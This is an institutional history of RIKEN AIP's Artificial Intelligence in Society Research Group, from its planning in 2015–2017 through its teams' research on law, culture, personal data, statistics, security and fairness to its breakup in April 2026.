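# Founding and Structure of RIKEN AIP's Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group

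## How the AIP center was founded and came to include a group on AI and society

Until 2026, the Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group (the Society group) was one of three research groups at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (the AIP center) in Tokyo. Its researchers studied the ethical, legal and social side of AI, while the other two groups worked on the technology itself.

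RIKEN is Japan's large, publicly funded research institute for the natural sciences and computing. It opened the AIP center in April 2016 with money from the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT). The center was the research base of a ten-year MEXT programme, the AIP project, which covered AI, big data, cybersecurity and the Internet of Things (machines and everyday objects that exchange data over networks). AIP stands for "Advanced Intelligence Project" in the center's name and "Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform" in the programme's name.

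Much of the public record of the center's founding comes from the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the Cabinet Office body that evaluates Japan's large research programmes. CSTI evaluated the AIP project in December 2015 and September 2016, and published minutes of the meetings in between. The planners also discussed ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) at those meetings.

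### The plan of 2015 and CSTI's objections

MEXT asked for 10 billion yen for fiscal 2016, which began on 1 April 2016, and wanted the project to run until the end of fiscal 2025. CSTI examines any new research programme that will cost the state about 30 billion yen or more in total, so MEXT had to defend the plan before the project could start. Over the autumn of 2015, MEXT officials and RIKEN answered questions from a panel that CSTI had drawn largely from engineering faculties and companies such as NEC, NTT and Fujitsu.

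MEXT proposed a "platform" that would have new AI methods at its core and also cover big data analysis, the Internet of Things and cybersecurity. In written answers to the council, MEXT described this platform as a combination of AI modules, large databases and visualisation tools that universities and companies could use for their own research. A new center would bring together leading researchers from Japan and abroad.

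The council published its conclusions on 18 December 2015. In CSTI's first evaluation of the AIP project (2015), its members agreed that the state should pay for such a project. Germany, the United States and China had large programmes to bring computing into manufacturing, and Japan was behind in research and short of skilled people. They were much less happy with the plan itself, which they found inadequate in many respects. MEXT had not explained what kind of society the project was meant to help bring about, what the platform was, or how the work would be split with other ministries. It also had no director for the center. CSTI told MEXT to find one as fast as possible and listed four matters that could not wait for the appointment:

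- the director's powers and support;
- the recruitment of good researchers;
- coordination with the other ministries;
- the involvement of industry from the start.

It also ordered a second evaluation before the main spending began.

CSTI first commented on ethics in the project in the same document. It expected ethical, social and institutional problems to emerge as the technology advanced, and it wrote that MEXT should provide for research and policy work on them. The remark is a single sentence at the end of a passage on the choice of research topics, after advice on the limits of deep learning, on brain science, on cybersecurity and on hardware. CSTI did not include ethics among the four urgent matters or ask for a dedicated group.

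### The center opens

RIKEN set up the center on 14 April 2016. Six weeks later, Masashi Sugiyama introduced himself to CSTI's panel as the center's director-designate in slides on the AIP project (Sugiyama, 2016). He was a professor at the University of Tokyo who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn rules from data. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University was to be special adviser. Sugiyama was still director-designate when the panel met again on 21 June, but CSTI's minutes of 27 July 2016 list him as center director, so he probably took office between those dates.

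Sugiyama's scientific plan, recorded in CSTI's minutes of the panel's first meeting (2016), was for the center to develop methods that learn accurately from limited information. American and European companies had far more money and data than any Japanese laboratory, and they led in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and usually needs very large numbers of examples. Sugiyama did not want to follow them. He argued that nobody can collect that many labelled examples for many important tasks, since only fifty or a hundred patients may have the same illness and condition, and an expert still has to mark the dangerous crack in a photograph of a bridge. The focus on limited information gave the center a strongly mathematical character from the beginning.

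Sugiyama also told the panel that the center would study the ethics of AI and its effects on society, using the humanities and social sciences as well as technical research. When a panel member asked how, he said that privacy, fairness and accountability were partly technical problems, and that researchers could, for example, design learning methods whose results people can explain to some degree. Researchers would need to discuss with lawyers and humanities scholars whether society would accept such methods, and he said that talks with humanities scholars had already begun. He wanted to combine the theory and the social questions in the same research.

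Another panel member doubted that this would be easy in Japan. The member said that ELSI research had grown up in American life science, where scientists took the lead and the National Institutes of Health set aside 5 percent of research money for social and ethical studies. In Japan, scientists tended to leave the subject to the humanities, and few legal scholars came forward to work on it. Sugiyama generally agreed but thought that privacy was becoming an exception. Lawyers and computer scientists had met at two symposiums on privacy that month, and one participant was due to join the center.

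The plan was more detailed by the panel's second meeting. CSTI's minutes of that meeting (2016) list five lines of work: basic AI research, the use of AI in science, applications to social problems, ethical and social issues, and training. RIKEN expected to start with twenty-odd researchers, only about a tenth of them full-time, because most of the suitable people already held university posts. Several panel members doubted that part-time researchers would spend enough time together to produce anything jointly.

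### The second evaluation

CSTI completed its second evaluation on 15 September 2016. By then the project had a first-year budget of 5.4 billion yen, a little over half of what MEXT had requested. CSTI's re-evaluation (2016) acknowledged that the center now had a director and had chosen some concrete targets, including supporting difficult surgery, diagnosing ageing infrastructure from the sound it makes when struck, and predicting extreme weather. The council found that the project still lacked an overall research strategy and a workable arrangement between the ministries.

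This time CSTI tied the social questions to the sale of products. Because a company that sells an AI system is responsible for the system's reliability and safety, the council considered it very important to develop technology that can explain why a system produced a result, and to study the social and institutional barriers to public acceptance.

A panel member speaking for industry had raised the concern in May, using the example of self-driving cars. If a manufacturer cannot explain why its car had an accident, the member said, it loses its customers' trust and its market. Sugiyama replied that researchers had proved, within a certain theoretical framework, that the most accurate prediction cannot be combined with a good explanation, and that deep learning favoured accuracy. He doubted that anyone could make deep learning fully explainable afterwards, and thought a new kind of learning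 method was more promising. In June, MEXT added a fallback for methods that nobody can explain. Engineers would build systems whose behaviour they could test, and which would immediately detect and control malfunctions.

Most of what CSTI wrote about explanation and acceptance thus concerned bringing research to market. Its 2015 evaluation had raised a broader concern about ethical problems in general. The council still asked MEXT to keep following its 2015 comments, which it reprinted in an appendix, and said it would check the response to both evaluations in fiscal 2017.

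### Three ministries and three research centers

Other ministries also funded AI research, and MEXT was not the first to do so. In May 2015, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's large research institute, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), opened an AI research center, where about 230 people worked by April 2016. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications relied on the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which already offered the public a speech translation app and a system that sorts Twitter messages after a disaster.

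In April 2016, on the prime minister's instructions, the three ministries formed a joint AI strategy council to steer this work. CSTI's panel was not convinced that the council could do so. At the June meeting, after the officials had left the room, one member remarked that the ministries seemed to have set up an umbrella body mainly because it would have looked bad not to have one. Another said that no overall division of roles existed yet. In its September re-evaluation, CSTI suggested an example of one, in which MEXT could establish the basic theory and the other two ministries could turn it into practical technology. It also wanted the research centers on one site.

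The resulting division was close to this. Sugiyama (2017) described it as follows in *The Challenge of the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project*, a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan.

| Research center | Ministry | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| AIP center | MEXT | Mathematical foundations and the next generation of basic AI methods |
| AIST's AI center | Economy, Trade and Industry | Industrial applications, and AI that works well with human intelligence |
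| NICT | Internal Affairs and Communications | Language processing and research that links brain science with information technology |

RIKEN opened its office in Nihonbashi, in central Tokyo, while AIST had chosen the Tokyo waterfront for its center, so the single site did not come about, at least at first.

Research on ethics and law does not fit neatly into this scheme. At the May meeting, a MEXT official said that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Cabinet Office were also looking into the subject, and that MEXT would exchange information with both. MEXT was also preparing research grants on law, ethics and institutions through the Japan Science and Technology Agency, and intended to connect the funded projects with RIKEN's work.

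The Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society (2017) delivered its report on 24 March 2017. Its members collected examples from transport, manufacturing, personal services and conversation, and sorted the shared issues under six headings: ethical, legal, economic, educational, social, and research and development. Under the last heading, they noted a need for research in the humanities and social sciences and for work across disciplines.

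### When the Society group appeared

Documents from 2016 suggest that the AIP center's three groups did not all exist when it was founded that year. RIKEN's own accounts do not give a date for the Society group. Two brochures, one from 2020 (RIKEN AIP, 2020) and one from the center's seventh year, give 2016 as the center's founding date and present the three groups as its structure, which could easily lead a reader to think that all three had existed from the start.

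In its September 2016 re-evaluation, CSTI described the center's research as divided into two fields. "Generic" technology makes as few assumptions as possible, so that people can use it for many purposes. "Goal-oriented" technology gives up some of that breadth to perform better in one field, such as medicine. CSTI did not mention a third field, but this is limited evidence that the center had none. The panel last heard from MEXT and RIKEN on 21 June, and a draft was ready by 27 July, so the description may have been some months old when the council adopted it. The passage also deals with the exchange of results between technical researchers, so CSTI had no particular need to mention anyone else.

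In the June minutes, the planners described ethical and social issues as the fourth of their five lines of work. But when they explained how the center would organise its researchers, they named only a generic group and a goal-oriented group, with no separate group for ethics.

The earliest known record of the Society group by name is Sugiyama's column of August 2017, which lists all three groups. RIKEN therefore most likely created this third group between late June 2016 and August 2017. Spring 2017 is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess, because Sugiyama wrote that the center began full-scale work in fiscal 2017, after the Nihonbashi office had opened. The World Economic Forum's profile of Koiti Hasida, who later directed the group, also places him at the center from 2017.

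CSTI had called for research on ethical and social issues before the center existed, but the record does not show that RIKEN formed the group in response. According to the MEXT official at the May 2016 meeting, the ministry had included ELSI in its plan since the budget request, which came before CSTI's first evaluation. The council may have strengthened MEXT's existing intention, and the advisory board's report appeared in time to do the same, but no known document connects either the council or the report to the decision to form a group. It is also unclear why RIKEN chose a separate group, given that Sugiyama had told the panel he wanted to pursue the theory and the social questions together.

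## What the group was for and how its teams divided the work

RIKEN created a separate group for social questions but staffed it largely with computer scientists and statisticians. In January 2026, only two of the Society group's six units mainly studied law, ethics or culture. The other four developed methods for using data or for making AI systems safer and fairer.

### The mandate

In his 2017 column, Sugiyama described the center's work in the group's field as analyzing how the spread of AI affects society. The topics he listed for discussion were the collection and circulation of data, the institutions and ethics society would need in order to accept AI, and the ethics of AI research itself.

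In a brochure three years later, RIKEN AIP (2020) gave the group a more practical task. The group would analyse AI's effects on society and work on responses to ethical, legal and social issues. A diagram in the brochure added proposals on institutions (the Japanese term covers laws and other formal arrangements). The summary of the group's work no longer included the ethics of AI research. It still included the circulation of data, but now as a system to develop.

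The Japanese wording had changed again by 2025, when RIKEN AIP's brochure described the group's field as ethical, social and other issues, without "legal". The change was probably editorial, because the English line beneath it still referred to legal systems, the introduction to the center kept the word "legal", and the group still had a team for law.

RIKEN AIP's *Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group*, the group's web page, listed the following units in January 2026.

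| Unit | Leader | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team | Hiroshi Nakagawa | Which ethical and legal rules should apply to AI? |
| Science, Technology and Society Team | Osamu Sakura | How does culture affect the way people see and adopt AI? |
| Decentralized Big Data Team | Koiti Hasida | How can people control their own data and still make full use of it? |
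| Business and Economic Information Fusion Analysis Team | Takahiro Hoshino | How can combined data sets improve official statistics and business decisions? |
| AI Security and Privacy Team | Jun Sakuma | How can engineers stop AI from leaking data or obeying attackers? |
| AI Safety and Reliability Unit | Hiromi Arai | How can AI be fair, open to explanation and respectful of privacy? |

### Law and culture

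Nakagawa's team studied privacy, accountability, trust and AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf. It examined Japanese law and foreign rules that affect Japan, such as the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR). From fiscal 2021 it also considered what should happen to people's personal data after death. RIKEN AIP nevertheless listed the team's main research field as computer science. Nakagawa had a technical background and co-wrote a 2016 paper with Arai on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published results reveal about any one person.

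Nakagawa described how the field had moved from ethics to law in the abstract of a talk (RIKEN AIP, 2024). Many organisations proposed ethical guidelines between 2017 and 2019, and from 2020 governments increasingly used them to write regulations such as the EU's AI Act.

One of the team's legal questions was whether an AI agent could have legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and make contracts. In the research poster *AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team*, Nakagawa (2025) traced the debate to Lawrence Solum's 1992 work. Solum considered the objection that AI lacks something essential, such as consciousness, feelings or free will. He answered that if a system behaved as though it had these things, nobody would have concrete grounds for denying that it did. Another objection is that punishing a machine would not satisfy its victims, because it feels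 no pain. Solum replied that companies feel no pain either, yet criminal law punishes them.

Nakagawa also discussed a more practical problem that Chopra and White raised in 2011. If an AI agent is only a tool, the law can treat whatever it knows as known to its user, but this becomes doubtful as agents grow more complex. The strongest opponent of legal personality for AI in Nakagawa's survey, Marshall (2023), argued that nobody had yet assessed AI's effects or built the guardrails to make it obey the law. This is an objection to granting legal personality now, and does not really answer Solum's question of whether it is possible in principle.

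A year earlier, Nakagawa (2024) had looked at image generators in *AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team*. Japanese copyright law lets developers train AI on protected works, on the reasoning that a computer in training does not enjoy the work as a person would. Someone who claims that a generated picture infringes copyright must prove that the picture both resembles the original and relied on it. Nakagawa thought that the way these programs work might amount to reliance, though lawyers were still debating the point. He also asked whether Japan could create a system for paying creators automatically, similar to JASRAC's system for music royalties.

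The team also surveyed the public. Nakagawa and Hiroaki Kikuchi, a visiting scientist, asked people how far they accept the use of their personal data. According to RIKEN AIP's *Annual Report FY2022*, they won an award for the survey at a Japanese computer security symposium in October 2022.

Sakura's team studied the public image of AI and robots in Japan and other East Asian countries, including its history and its treatment in science fiction. He argued that most proposals on AI ethics came from the West, but that relations between people and man-made objects vary between cultures. On RIKEN AIP's page about the team, the researchers contrasted Christian thought, which separates humans from animals, with a Buddhist view of humans as part of nature, and they expected public images of AI to differ accordingly. This hypothesis was very broad, since East Asian countries may differ from one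 another as much as from the West, though the team planned to compare them.

In December 2022 Sakura chaired an online symposium on "techno-animism", the idea that machines can have something like a spirit. The organisers, who wanted neither to promote the idea nor to dismiss it, asked anthropologists, philosophers and robot researchers how it would have to change to become useful. Haruka Maeda, a member of the team, won a student award for a paper on when an algorithm's judgement becomes discrimination. Its example was COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

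### Hasida's scheme for personal data

Hasida's team worked on a document format that people could write and read accurately with help from AI, and on technology that lets people and companies keep control of private data and still use it fully. The 2020 brochure described only the team's work on the document format. By 2025, the brochure listed the private data technology first.

The second subject began before Hasida joined the center. In Hasida (2017), in *Decentralized PDS and information bank*, he argued that different service providers must share data about the same customer if their services are to be as valuable as possible together. They usually do this through an intermediary that holds everyone's data. Hasida proposed a "personal data store" without an intermediary, which he named the Personal Life Repository (PLR). While still writing from the University of Tokyo, Hasida (2016)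 described how such a system would work. Applied to an imaginary elderly man who has a doctor and a home-care company, the steps are as follows:

1. The man, or someone acting for him, manages his records with an app on his own device.
2. He decides which records to share with the doctor and which with the care company.
3. The doctor and the company coordinate their services through the data he shares, without having to exchange data directly. Hasida thought that even competing businesses could cooperate in this way.
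4. A medical researcher who needs his data asks for his consent, collects the data, analyses them and then deletes them, keeping only the results.

Hasida expected the last step to save money as well as reduce risk. He wrote that medical studies rarely analyse data from 100,000 people or more and that 1,000 or fewer are usually enough, so permanently storing the data of 100,000 people is wasteful. *Distributed Big Data* argues in its abstract that a central store can leak everyone's data at once, while a leak from a decentralised one exposes only part of one person's data.

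Under this scheme, people would still have to rely on the researcher's honesty or on the law, because a researcher in the fourth step could keep a copy. Individuals also have more to manage, and the elderly people who might benefit most may find the app difficult. The center's annual report for fiscal 2022 lists a seminar on using PLR and smartphones at the city hall of Minami-Alps, west of Tokyo.

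Hasida continued the work at RIKEN. In *Multi-Perspective Information Sharing Environment with Decentralized PDS for Supporting the Elderly*, Shibata, Tsumura and Hasida (2022) used PLR to share information among people who support the elderly. All three gave the AIP center as their affiliation. The University of Tokyo was also involved with the system, and its *Smart Society Using Decentralized PDS* lists RIKEN as a research collaborator.

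Hasida later made a much larger claim for decentralised data. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) listed him, as director of the Society group, among the managers of its long-term "Moonshot" projects. JST's project summary, *Freedom of Mind and Value Co-Creation through Decentralized Data Management*, describes centralised AI and businesses that compete for people's attention as threats to freedom of mind and democracy. Hasida wanted each person to have a personal AI, and only that AI would make full use of the person's data. The project was meant to demonstrate that this creates more value than centralised AI, so the summary states aims and is not evidence that the approach works.

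### Hoshino's work on official statistics

Hoshino's team specialised in data fusion, which combines data sets that different organisations collected in different ways. Companies have enormous records of purchases and movements, but according to RIKEN AIP's description of the team, these records are often biased, for instance because they cover only certain people. Governments choose participants for their surveys more carefully, but the surveys are expensive and many households refuse to answer.

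*Business and Economic Information Fusion Analysis Team* (Hoshino, 2022) described a project under an agreement between the AIP center and the government's statistics center. Japan has two large surveys of household spending. One covers 90,000 households, enough for separate figures on individual metropolitan areas, but runs only once every five years, in October and November, so it misses seasonal changes in spending. The other runs all year but covers only 9,000 households, too few for detailed breakdowns. Officials working on taxes or welfare payments need yearly averages for small categories of households, which neither survey provides by itself.

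The team developed a method for combining the two. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the principle, though not the team's actual formula. Suppose that in the large survey, single pensioners in one city spend 150,000 yen a month in autumn. In the small survey, single pensioners across Japan spend 4 percent more in an average month than in autumn. The yearly average for single pensioners in that city is then about 150,000 × 1.04 = 156,000 yen a month.

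This estimate assumes the city follows the national seasonal pattern. If its winters are unusually cold and heating bills are high, the true figure may be larger. A method for official use has to deal with such differences. Hoshino reported that the government was going to adopt the team's method for one of its "fundamental statistics", a category of official statistics defined by law.

The team also used company data to estimate industrial production, whose official index appears two months late. The government already used a survey to predict the index, but its predictions were badly wrong at unusual times, such as during the pandemic's states of emergency. Hoshino's team added location and operating data from trucks. The coefficient of determination, which measures the share of the variation in the index that a model explains, rose from 0.875 to 0.982 for the Chubu region in central Japan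 and from 0.699 to 0.879 for capital goods, such as machinery. These are large improvements, although a model that fits past months this well may do worse on new ones.

Truck data were less informative about the stock market. More than 11 million truck records accounted for about 17 percent of the variance in share-price movements (Hoshino, 2026, in *Business and Economic Information Fusion Analysis Team*).

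The team worked with Japan's institute of certified public accountants to examine the claim that AI could replace half of all occupations. Researchers from the center and accounting scholars rated how likely AI was to replace separate parts of an accountant's work. They thought replacement was much less likely for most parts than earlier studies had, even 30 years ahead. Hoshino attributed the difference to the earlier raters' lack of specialist knowledge and their failure to divide jobs into tasks. The new ratings predate ChatGPT, so experts might answer differently today.

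Hoshino also contributed to policy directly, as a member of the Consumer Commission, which can make recommendations to the prime minister, and of government working groups on the use of data in policymaking.

### Security, privacy and fairness

Sakuma's team tried to prevent AI systems from revealing private information from their training data, and to prevent attackers from manipulating the systems' behaviour. The researchers often designed attacks themselves, which shows where a system needs protection.

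One of the team's attacks targeted federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. *AI Security and Privacy Team* (Sakuma, 2025) describes the attack on boosting trees, models that add up the answers of many small decision trees. The attacker inserts a malicious tree into the shared model, which then leaks a private attribute of the people in the data. In the team's study, the attack always recovered the attribute's true value. Keeping data in separate places is therefore not enough to protect privacy if the owners train a model together, and this would also apply to data in a scheme like Hasida's.

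The team also worked on fairness. One of the papers in Sakuma (2026), in *AI Security and Privacy Team*, is about adjusting a model's predictions after training to achieve "demographic parity", which requires the predictions to follow the same distribution in different groups of people. Sakuma was interested in fairness before the center existed, and in 2022 a European machine-learning conference gave an honourable mention to a 2012 paper on the subject that he had co-written.

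Arai's unit shared these interests but paid more attention to people. According to RIKEN AIP, it combined machine learning and computer security with research on how people interact with computers. Many AI systems learn from examples labelled by paid online workers, and they can pick up the workers' prejudices. *AI Safety and Reliability Unit* (Arai, 2026) lists two papers on using a computer to guide such workers towards fairer judgements. The Japan AI Safety Institute appears to have noticed this work, as it included the development and testing of such guidance in a list of projects by Japanese research bodies (Japan AISI, 2025).

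The unit also studied how someone might disguise a model's behaviour with a false explanation. This complicates CSTI's 2016 hope that explanation could help win public acceptance. An explanation helps the public only if it is accurate, and a company with an unfair model has a reason to offer a misleading one.

The unit also studied ordinary internet use. Researchers analysed whether people click on fact-checking information and tried to influence this by presenting it differently. They also examined "dark patterns", website designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make. One paper found that the effort of avoiding these designs may damage users' trust in the company using them.

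### Visiting scientists and students

Nakagawa's team had almost no staff of its own. RIKEN AIP's page lists Nakagawa and 13 visiting scientists, researchers who generally have their main job elsewhere. They included Arisa Ema, who works on AI governance; Mayu Terada, a professor at Hitotsubashi University; and Tatsuhiko Inatani, whom the conference programme *GS-11 AI and Society* (2025) lists at Kyoto University's law school.

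This arrangement brought lawyers into a center for machine learning, but it makes the team's own output hard to measure. Terada, for example, led a JST project on generative AI and law and listed both Hitotsubashi and the AIP center as affiliations (Terada 2024). The team also had at least one postdoctoral researcher, Takuya Mizukami, who held the post in June 2022 and later appeared among the visiting scientists.

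The other units were only partly similar. The table gives the staff on their web pages, which date from different times.

| Leader | Visiting scientists | Other staff besides the leader |
|---|---:|---|
| Nakagawa | 13 | None |
| Sakura | 5 | Deputy director, 1 part-time worker |
| Hasida | 9 | 1 postdoctoral researcher, 1 technical scientist |
| Hoshino | 3 | 1 postdoctoral researcher, 12 part-time workers |
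| Sakuma | 6 | 1 research scientist, 1 postdoctoral researcher, 1 junior research associate, 22 student trainees, 5 part-time workers |
| Arai | 9 | 1 postdoctoral researcher, 1 part-time worker |

Hasida and Arai also relied mainly on visitors, while Hoshino had mostly part-time workers. Sakuma's team was by far the largest because of its students. RIKEN AIP's member list dates from after the center's reorganisation in April 2026, but an earlier list shows the same pattern. In 2016, CSTI's panel had worried that part-time researchers would spend too little time together. Within the Society group, this concern applied most clearly to the law team.

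## How the group stood beside the technical groups, and how it changed until 2026

The Society group was the smallest of the AIP center's three research groups. It usually had six teams or units, while the two technical groups together had about 30 to 40. In April 2026, after the AIP project had ended, RIKEN replaced all three groups. Three of the Society group's units moved to new groups, and the other three were no longer on the center's list.

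### Teams, staff and money

The Generic Technology Research Group worked on theory and general-purpose methods, and the Goal-Oriented Technology Research Group worked on technology for particular fields such as medicine. The table gives the number of teams and units in RIKEN AIP's brochures of April 2020, April 2021, August 2023, 2024 and 2025, excluding the unit that runs the center's computers.

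| Brochure | Generic | Goal-Oriented | Society | Society group's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2020 | 18 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| April 2021 | 17 | 19 | 7 | 16% |
| August 2023 | 12 | 17 | 6 | 17% |
| 2024 | 13 | 17 | 6 | 17% |
| 2025 | 16 | 24 | 6 | 13% |

The Society group's share rose until 2023 only because the technical groups were shrinking. The technical groups then grew quickly, gaining eleven new teams between the 2024 and 2025 brochures, on subjects including robot learning, astrophysics and chemical reactions. The Society group gained none. Two of the eleven new teams, on social choice and explainable AI, touched on social questions, but RIKEN placed both in the technical groups.

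RIKEN published staff numbers for the whole center but apparently not for each group. Sugiyama's slides of January 2024 list 137 full-time researchers, 284 visiting scientists and 96 students at the center in December 2023. The web pages of the Society group's units list 45 visiting scientists, about 16 percent of the center's total and close to the group's share of teams. They list only five research scientists and postdoctoral researchers, a much smaller share of the full-time staff. This comparison is rough because the dates differ and the 137 may include team directors.

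The center's budget rose from 1.45 billion yen in fiscal 2016 to 3.249 billion in fiscal 2020, according to MEXT's interim evaluation (2020). It was still 3.249 billion yen in fiscal 2023, according to a MEXT budget review (2023). MEXT's slides of January 2024 show a proposed 3.077 billion yen for the following fiscal year, a cut of about 5 percent. These sums exclude the research grants that JST awarded under the same project. None of these documents gives a budget for the Society group, so they don't show whether its share of the money matched its share of the teams.

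### The changes of 2020

The number of teams in the Society group hardly changed, but their subjects did. A chart in MEXT's follow-up to the interim evaluation (2022) shows the teams that RIKEN closed, moved or created in fiscal 2020 and 2021. The changes below come from that chart and the brochures.

| Subject of the team or unit | Leader | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between people and AI | Toyoaki Nishida | Gone by April 2020 |
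| AI ethics in support of creative work | Koichi Hori | Gone by April 2020 |
| Information law | Masatomo Suzuki | Gone by April 2020 |
| Privacy and social institutions | Hiroshi Nakagawa | Renamed by April 2020 as the AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team |
| Business and economic data | Takahiro Hoshino | Moved from the Goal-Oriented group by April 2020 |
| AI security and privacy | Jun Sakuma | Moved from the Goal-Oriented group by April 2020 |
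| AI safety and reliability | Hiromi Arai | New between April 2020 and April 2021 |
| AI ethics and society | Shoko Suzuki | Gone between April 2021 and August 2023 |

Until early 2020 the group therefore appears to have had seven teams, and judging by their names, five of them worked mainly on ethics, law or culture. That number fell to three of six teams after the changes of April 2020, and to two of six by August 2023. These changes led to the group of January 2026, in which most units were technical.

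MEXT gave two reasons for the April 2020 reorganisation. RIKEN had merged small teams and teams whose subjects had grown close. MEXT also considered that the center had laid enough of a foundation to turn to practical use, through work such as researchers' proposals on the legal system for a society in which AI is widespread. If Nakagawa was right about the turn from guidelines to regulation in 2020, RIKEN reduced the number of teams working on such questions just as the legal work was becoming more concrete. Nakagawa's renamed team may have taken over some of the information law team's work, but MEXT did not say which teams had merged.

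The reorganisation affected the Society group more than the others, removing three of its seven teams, compared with five of the 45 in the technical groups.

Shoko Suzuki's team lasted somewhat longer. It responded to both exaggerated hopes for AI and vague fears that machines would rule society. In the 2021 brochure, the team said it aimed to establish an ethical foundation that would let people and technology develop together, which meant reconsidering the limits of human intelligence and what it means to be human. RIKEN AIP's later brochures do not explain why the team ended.

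The group also changed directors around this time. Nakagawa was group director in January 2019, according to a RIKEN AIP notice. By April 2020, Sugiyama held the post while also directing the center and the Generic group. Hasida had taken over by April 2021 and was still group director in January 2026. Sugiyama may have filled the post temporarily between Nakagawa and Hasida.

### The evaluations of 2020 and 2022

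MEXT's Information Committee, a panel of experts mostly from universities and companies, evaluated the center in the first half of 2020. Members with a conflict of interest, including the center's deputy director Naonori Ueda, did not take part. The committee recommended that the project continue.

The interim evaluation was favourable about ethical and social research. The committee counted the center's arrangements for studying ELSI among the features that made its work innovative, and credited the Society group with several results:

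- It had led Japanese discussions of AI ethics, including those on the Cabinet Office's principles for "human-centric" AI.
- It had helped to write *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of ethical guidelines from the engineering association IEEE.
- It had developed and tested a system in which people keep records of their learning and achievements under decentralised management.
- It had held seminars and international conferences on AI, culture and philosophy.

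The committee mostly called for a clearer vision for the center, closer cooperation between the groups, and faster decisions about which groups and projects to support. It made no specific recommendation about ethical or social research.

In the follow-up of February 2022, MEXT and RIKEN set out the center's goals for the end of fiscal 2025, including a society in which everyone can trust AI. The targets for this goal were vague, such as to understand and improve the relationship between AI and society. A more detailed plan, based on the government's AI strategy, included surveys and proposals on ethics and law. It also included mathematical work on ethical problems, mainly theory and technology to remove bias from data and algorithms. This mathematical approach suits a center for machine learning and makes progress easier to check, but it covers only part of AI ethics. For example, removing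 bias from an algorithm does not settle who should be liable for its mistakes.

MEXT presented the group's work on guidelines as one of the center's four outstanding results. It named five researchers, including Nakagawa, Sakura and Arisa Ema, and wrote that several national and international guidelines had adopted their proposals. These were the two mentioned in 2020, the communications ministry's principles for the use of AI networks, and an international technical report on ergonomics. This is the best evidence that the group influenced policy, although MEXT did not identify which passages came from the group's researchers.

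There is less evidence that the group worked closely with the technical groups. The center described its combination of basic, applied and ELSI research as having few parallels in the world, and wrote that researchers from these fields cooperated closely. But its two examples of joint work between teams, a mathematical proof about a type of neural network and a method for finding drugs against the nerve disease ALS, both came from the technical groups. Two examples are not a full record, but they do little to show that the center had achieved Sugiyama's 2016 aim of pursuing theory and social questions together.

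The center's measures of success also suited technical research better. MEXT counted publications, patents, partner institutions and trials in real settings, and considered adding papers accepted at leading AI conferences. It had no numerical measure for contributions to laws or guidelines, although it assessed the economic and social impact of research in words. The Information Committee had warned in 2020 that counting papers would not measure what the state wanted from the center.

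CSTI reviewed the center again in February and March 2022, this time mainly to check whether MEXT's own evaluation was sound. According to MEXT's report on CSTI's interim evaluation (2022), the council found the evaluation appropriate overall but thought it somewhat unclear whether MEXT had applied each criterion objectively. It asked for measurable goals and a clearer account of how the center served national strategy.

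CSTI also wanted MEXT to revisit the problems CSTI had raised before the center opened. The examples in MEXT's summary are cooperation with other ministries and working conditions for researchers. The main points do not include ethical and social research, which CSTI had called for in 2015.

### Planning for the end of the project

In a paper of 25 January 2024, a little over two years before MEXT's subsidy was due to end, the Information Committee warned that the center was already finding it hard to start projects and hire researchers because its future was undecided. The committee asked whether the center should revise its mission in response to developments in society, set clearer center-wide research goals, and be able to react quickly to new technical trends. These questions suggested a reorganisation, but not necessarily less research on society.

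A month later, Sugiyama still presented ethical and legal questions as one of the center's five priorities. His February 2024 slides mention ethical guidelines, standards for fairness and reliability, and new ways for people to manage their personal data.

In March, the Information Committee described fierce international competition in AI, led by private US companies, and reported criticism that Japan was far behind. It also noted growing demand for rules and research on safety. Japan had just opened its AI Safety Institute at another public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, so RIKEN was no longer the only obvious place for publicly funded work on safe AI. However, no known document connects the AI Safety Institute to the end of the Society group.

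RIKEN AIP gave no hint of that end in its public statements. In the 2025 brochure, Sugiyama announced that the center would continue after the ten-year project and said it remained committed to social issues such as "fairness, safety, legal systems, and governance".

### The reorganisation of April 2026

The new structure began with fiscal 2026. RIKEN AIP's brochure of April 2026 lists three groups:

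- The Mathematical Intelligence Group, with 17 teams and units under Sugiyama, studies the mathematical principles of machine learning.
- The Domain Intelligence Group, with 14 teams under Ueda, combines AI with knowledge from particular fields, especially the sciences.
- The Physical Intelligence Group, with seven teams under Tatsuya Harada, works on robots and other systems that act in the real world.

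The first two broadly continue the former technical groups and kept their directors. The third consists mostly of robotics and computing teams from the Goal-Oriented group. The Society group has no direct successor, and its six units fared as follows.

| Unit | Leader | Position from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Economic Information Fusion Analysis Team | Takahiro Hoshino | Mathematical Intelligence Group |
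| AI Safety and Reliability Unit | Hiromi Arai | Mathematical Intelligence Group |
| AI Security and Privacy Team | Jun Sakuma | Physical Intelligence Group |
| AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team | Hiroshi Nakagawa | Not listed |
| Science, Technology and Society Team | Osamu Sakura | Not listed |
| Decentralized Big Data Team | Koiti Hasida | Not listed |

In July 2026, RIKEN's own page about the center listed the same groups and teams. In June, RIKEN AIP's *Organization* page still showed the old structure, with Hasida as group director, most likely because nobody had updated it.

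The center shrank from 46 teams and units in the 2025 brochure to 38. The Society group lost three of its six, a much larger share than the technical groups, which lost five of 40, on subjects including brain imaging, sound recognition and the use of stem cells to predict disease. Harada also gave up a medical AI team and now leads one on intelligence in the real world.

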